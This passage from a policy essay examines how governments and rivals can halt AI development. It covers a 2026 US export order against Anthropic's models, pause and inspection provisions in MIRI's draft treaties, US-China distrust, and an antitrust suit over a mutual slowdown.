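In the earlier payoff example, a halt was worth $300 million to a rival with a weak claim. Suppose the Commission grants a halt after only 1 percent of such complaints, and the rival learns nothing. The chance of a halt is then worth $3 million, less than the $5 million cost of filing. But filling in a form is much cheaper than a lawsuit. If the complaint costs $500,000, the rival gains $2.5 million on average, and the Commission's staff have to deal with the complaint.

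The Commission's discretion makes weak complaints unlikely to succeed, but does little to discourage them. It also moves the risk of abuse from the complainant to the regulator, which may have political or industrial aims of its own. Discretion protects a developer only if the regulator checks the complaints it receives and gives reasons for its decisions.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States government showed how a halt can happen without those protections. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's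 own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It describes the episode as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

Anthropic had very little chance to respond. A source at the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and given it 90 minutes to withdraw the models (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials say they had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily.

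Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Did a competitor cause it?

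A warning from Amazon set off the events. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

Amazon partly competes with Anthropic because it also builds AI models, but it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's, and that it is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

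Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning, but does not name them. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a source who said that Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns. Some of the callers may have been direct competitors, but no published evidence shows that any competitor asked for the halt or raised a concern it did not believe in.

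The government also had its own reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the June order deliberately targeted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Officials complain in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that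 Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and did not take the problem seriously.

It is also hard to tell whether the halt was justified. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government had overreacted. Officials believed the bypass gave users dangerous abilities but did not publish their analysis.

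Anthropic's competitors had about two and a half weeks to win over its customers, whether or not any competitor had asked for the order. If one did ask, it would have faced none of the usual checks, because a company can telephone a minister without posting a bond, certifying its claims or appearing on a public record. A modest remedy would be to require officials to record which companies contacted them before a halt and publish the names once it ends. People with a genuine security warning could still call, but a rival would have to expect questions about its motives.

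Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent and fair. Two months later the government completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A developer that cannot read the rules will find it hard to show that a competitor's complaint falls outside them.

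### A draft treaty with pause orders

No treaty yet lets one country seek a halt to another's AI training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has published two drafts of one. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which MIRI published in November 2025.

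Both would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This is a low limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

In the website draft, a new international agency monitors AI development. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause one run or a class of runs until it considers them safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome" or set a maximum length for a pause. That flexibility helps when nobody knows in advance what a dangerous model will do, but it also makes it easier for a rival to argue for a pause.

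A member country can also request a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A 15-member council decides whether to approve it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, but none has a veto. An inspection needs eight votes, a majority of the council, which makes this a green-light rule like the test ban treaty's.

In the second draft, the council at first consists of only the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says that they act by unanimous consensus, and that either can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the monitoring.

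| | Website draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an inspection | At least 8 of 15 council members | The United States and China together |
| Who can approve a monitored run | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| Who can pause a run | The agency | The technical body, subject to either country's veto |

### One request under both versions

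Suppose an American company is carrying out the country's largest permitted training run and has declared 8 × 10²³ operations. China says the company is also using undeclared chips, which would bring the total to 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit, and wants the run stopped. The steps would be the same if the United States accused China.

Under the website draft, China could first send its concern to the United States, the agency's director and the council. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the procedure borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and that even five days may be too slow for software. China could also skip this stage and ask for an inspection.

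The council would then vote. The draft does not bar the requester or the target from voting, and it sets no deadline, whereas the test ban treaty sets one of 96 hours. If China and the United States can each count on their own vote and those of two allies, the other nine members decide. China needs five of them to vote for the inspection, so a member that stays away helps the United States as much as one that votes no.

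If China wins the vote, the United States must open the site within 24 hours. During that time the agency or officials from any treaty member may search people and vehicles leaving the site, including private cars, which the chemical weapons treaty exempts. This closes a gap, but it could let Chinese officials search engineers on their way home from an American data centre. Leaving these searches to the agency's own staff would protect secrets better.

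The United States has more protection during inspections. Both it and China must approve the inspectors, who may give the council only information relevant to the treaty. Because either country could delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors, the agency is supposed to keep lists of approved ones ready.

The request does not halt the run. If the inspectors find that the run exceeds the limit, the United States must stop it, and the company can resume only with the agency's permission. If China is wrong, the company loses some time and perhaps some secrets, but no training unless it chose to pause.

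China could then try again, since the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, or about one every 18 days. The cap limits harassment, but a country with something to hide could use it up by having friendly governments request harmless inspections. The council could raise the cap by a majority vote, which would solve that problem but weaken the protection against harassment.

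Under the later version, China's request would probably fail. The council must decide unanimously, and MIRI's description of its rules includes no exception for decisions about a member's own conduct. The United States could therefore refuse the inspection and, if the technical body paused the run, veto the pause. Refusing would look suspicious, and China could respond by refusing American requests, but a country that really was cheating would accept those consequences.

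MIRI proposes that both countries keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, so that neither depends entirely on inspections the other can block. Intelligence services would be better at finding a large data centre than at learning what a known one is computing.

China would have a better chance before the run started. In the later version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a monitored run, so China could delay it by withholding approval, without an accusation or a council vote. This is a stronger power than any in the website draft, where the agency decides and silence counts as approval. Even under that draft, the agency can extend its 30-day review as often as it likes, although the target can appeal against excessive delay.

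The United States could likewise request a halt to China's largest training run, and fear of retaliation would discourage both countries from making such requests. If deterrence failed, neither country would train anything above 10²² operations, an outcome MIRI would probably object to less than either government would.

### Penalties for abusive requests

The website draft has no penalty for an abusive inspection request. It leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention's review of abusive requests and has nothing like the test ban treaty's suspensions. MIRI's summary of the later version mentions no such penalty either, but it omits many details of the full report, which is more than fifty pages long.

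Under the website draft, a country with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes. These should be a last resort. The council reviews each action afterwards and can impose restrictions on the country responsible, or call for sanctions, if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate.

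Under the draft treaty, China would need eight votes to send inspectors into an American data centre but could sabotage it without a vote. In an emergency, it would not have to try sanctions first. Penalising the saboteur afterwards would do little for the target if the training run were already lost, and a government that hoped to overtake its competitor might accept sanctions as the penalty.

The later version appears to weaken even this check. The council still reviews cyber and military actions, but if it can act only by consensus, the attacking country could block a finding against itself. In a council of two, excluding the attacker from the vote would leave the target as the only judge, so an independent panel would have to decide.

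### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

A veto for each country makes sense if neither trusts the other's reasons for wanting a halt. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would benefit China. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would stop if the United States did.

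The Chinese government's complaint is broader. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. This criticism is aimed at measures such as chip export controls and does not claim that calls for a pause are an American trick. But a government that already believes the United States wants to hold it back would probably see a proposed training limit as another attempt to do so.

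Scher and colleagues partly agree with the American critics. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They propose that both countries stop and that each be able to check the other to its own satisfaction. Some Chinese scientists also favour limits that governments can verify. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Western researchers supported a July 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that called for verifiable red lines.

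Verification addresses the fear that the other side will cheat, but a limit can still hurt one side more when both obey it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and could expose sensitive information. An American official could therefore trust every inspection report and still think the deal favours China. Supporters would have to argue that the danger to both countries outweighs the value of the lead, and verification cannot settle that question.

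The two governments are still far from such an agreement. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Neither country could use commitments this vague to demand an inspection of the other. A channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States announced after a summit in September, may be more useful at first, because a government could use it to ask about a worrying event without formally accusing anyone.

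### When competitors agree to slow down together

Companies that propose a mutual pause can also be suspected of colluding. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to AP, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

A mutual pause looks attractive as a filter because it removes most of what a company could gain by stopping only its competitor. But customers may lose from it, because if four companies all delay their next models, each can keep selling its current one without fear of a better product, and subscribers wait longer for an improvement. Unlike Elon Musk's suit, which accused OpenAI of cutting off a competitor's money, this suit accuses competitors of cooperating too much.

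The subscribers can't win with speeches alone, because American antitrust law requires an actual agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may simply share an opinion. The companies' leaders also disagreed about what the law allows. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one.

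A waiver would let competitors discuss a real danger without fear of a lawsuit, but they could also use it to hide an agreement that mainly protects their profits. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies could avoid some of the legal risk by asking a government to impose the pause. The constitutional right to petition generally protects competitors who lobby together for a rule, just as it makes it hard to punish a drug company for a doubtful safety complaint. An official would decide whether the danger justified the delay. An order would also bind companies that never agreed to the pause, including any newcomer the others might want to slow down.
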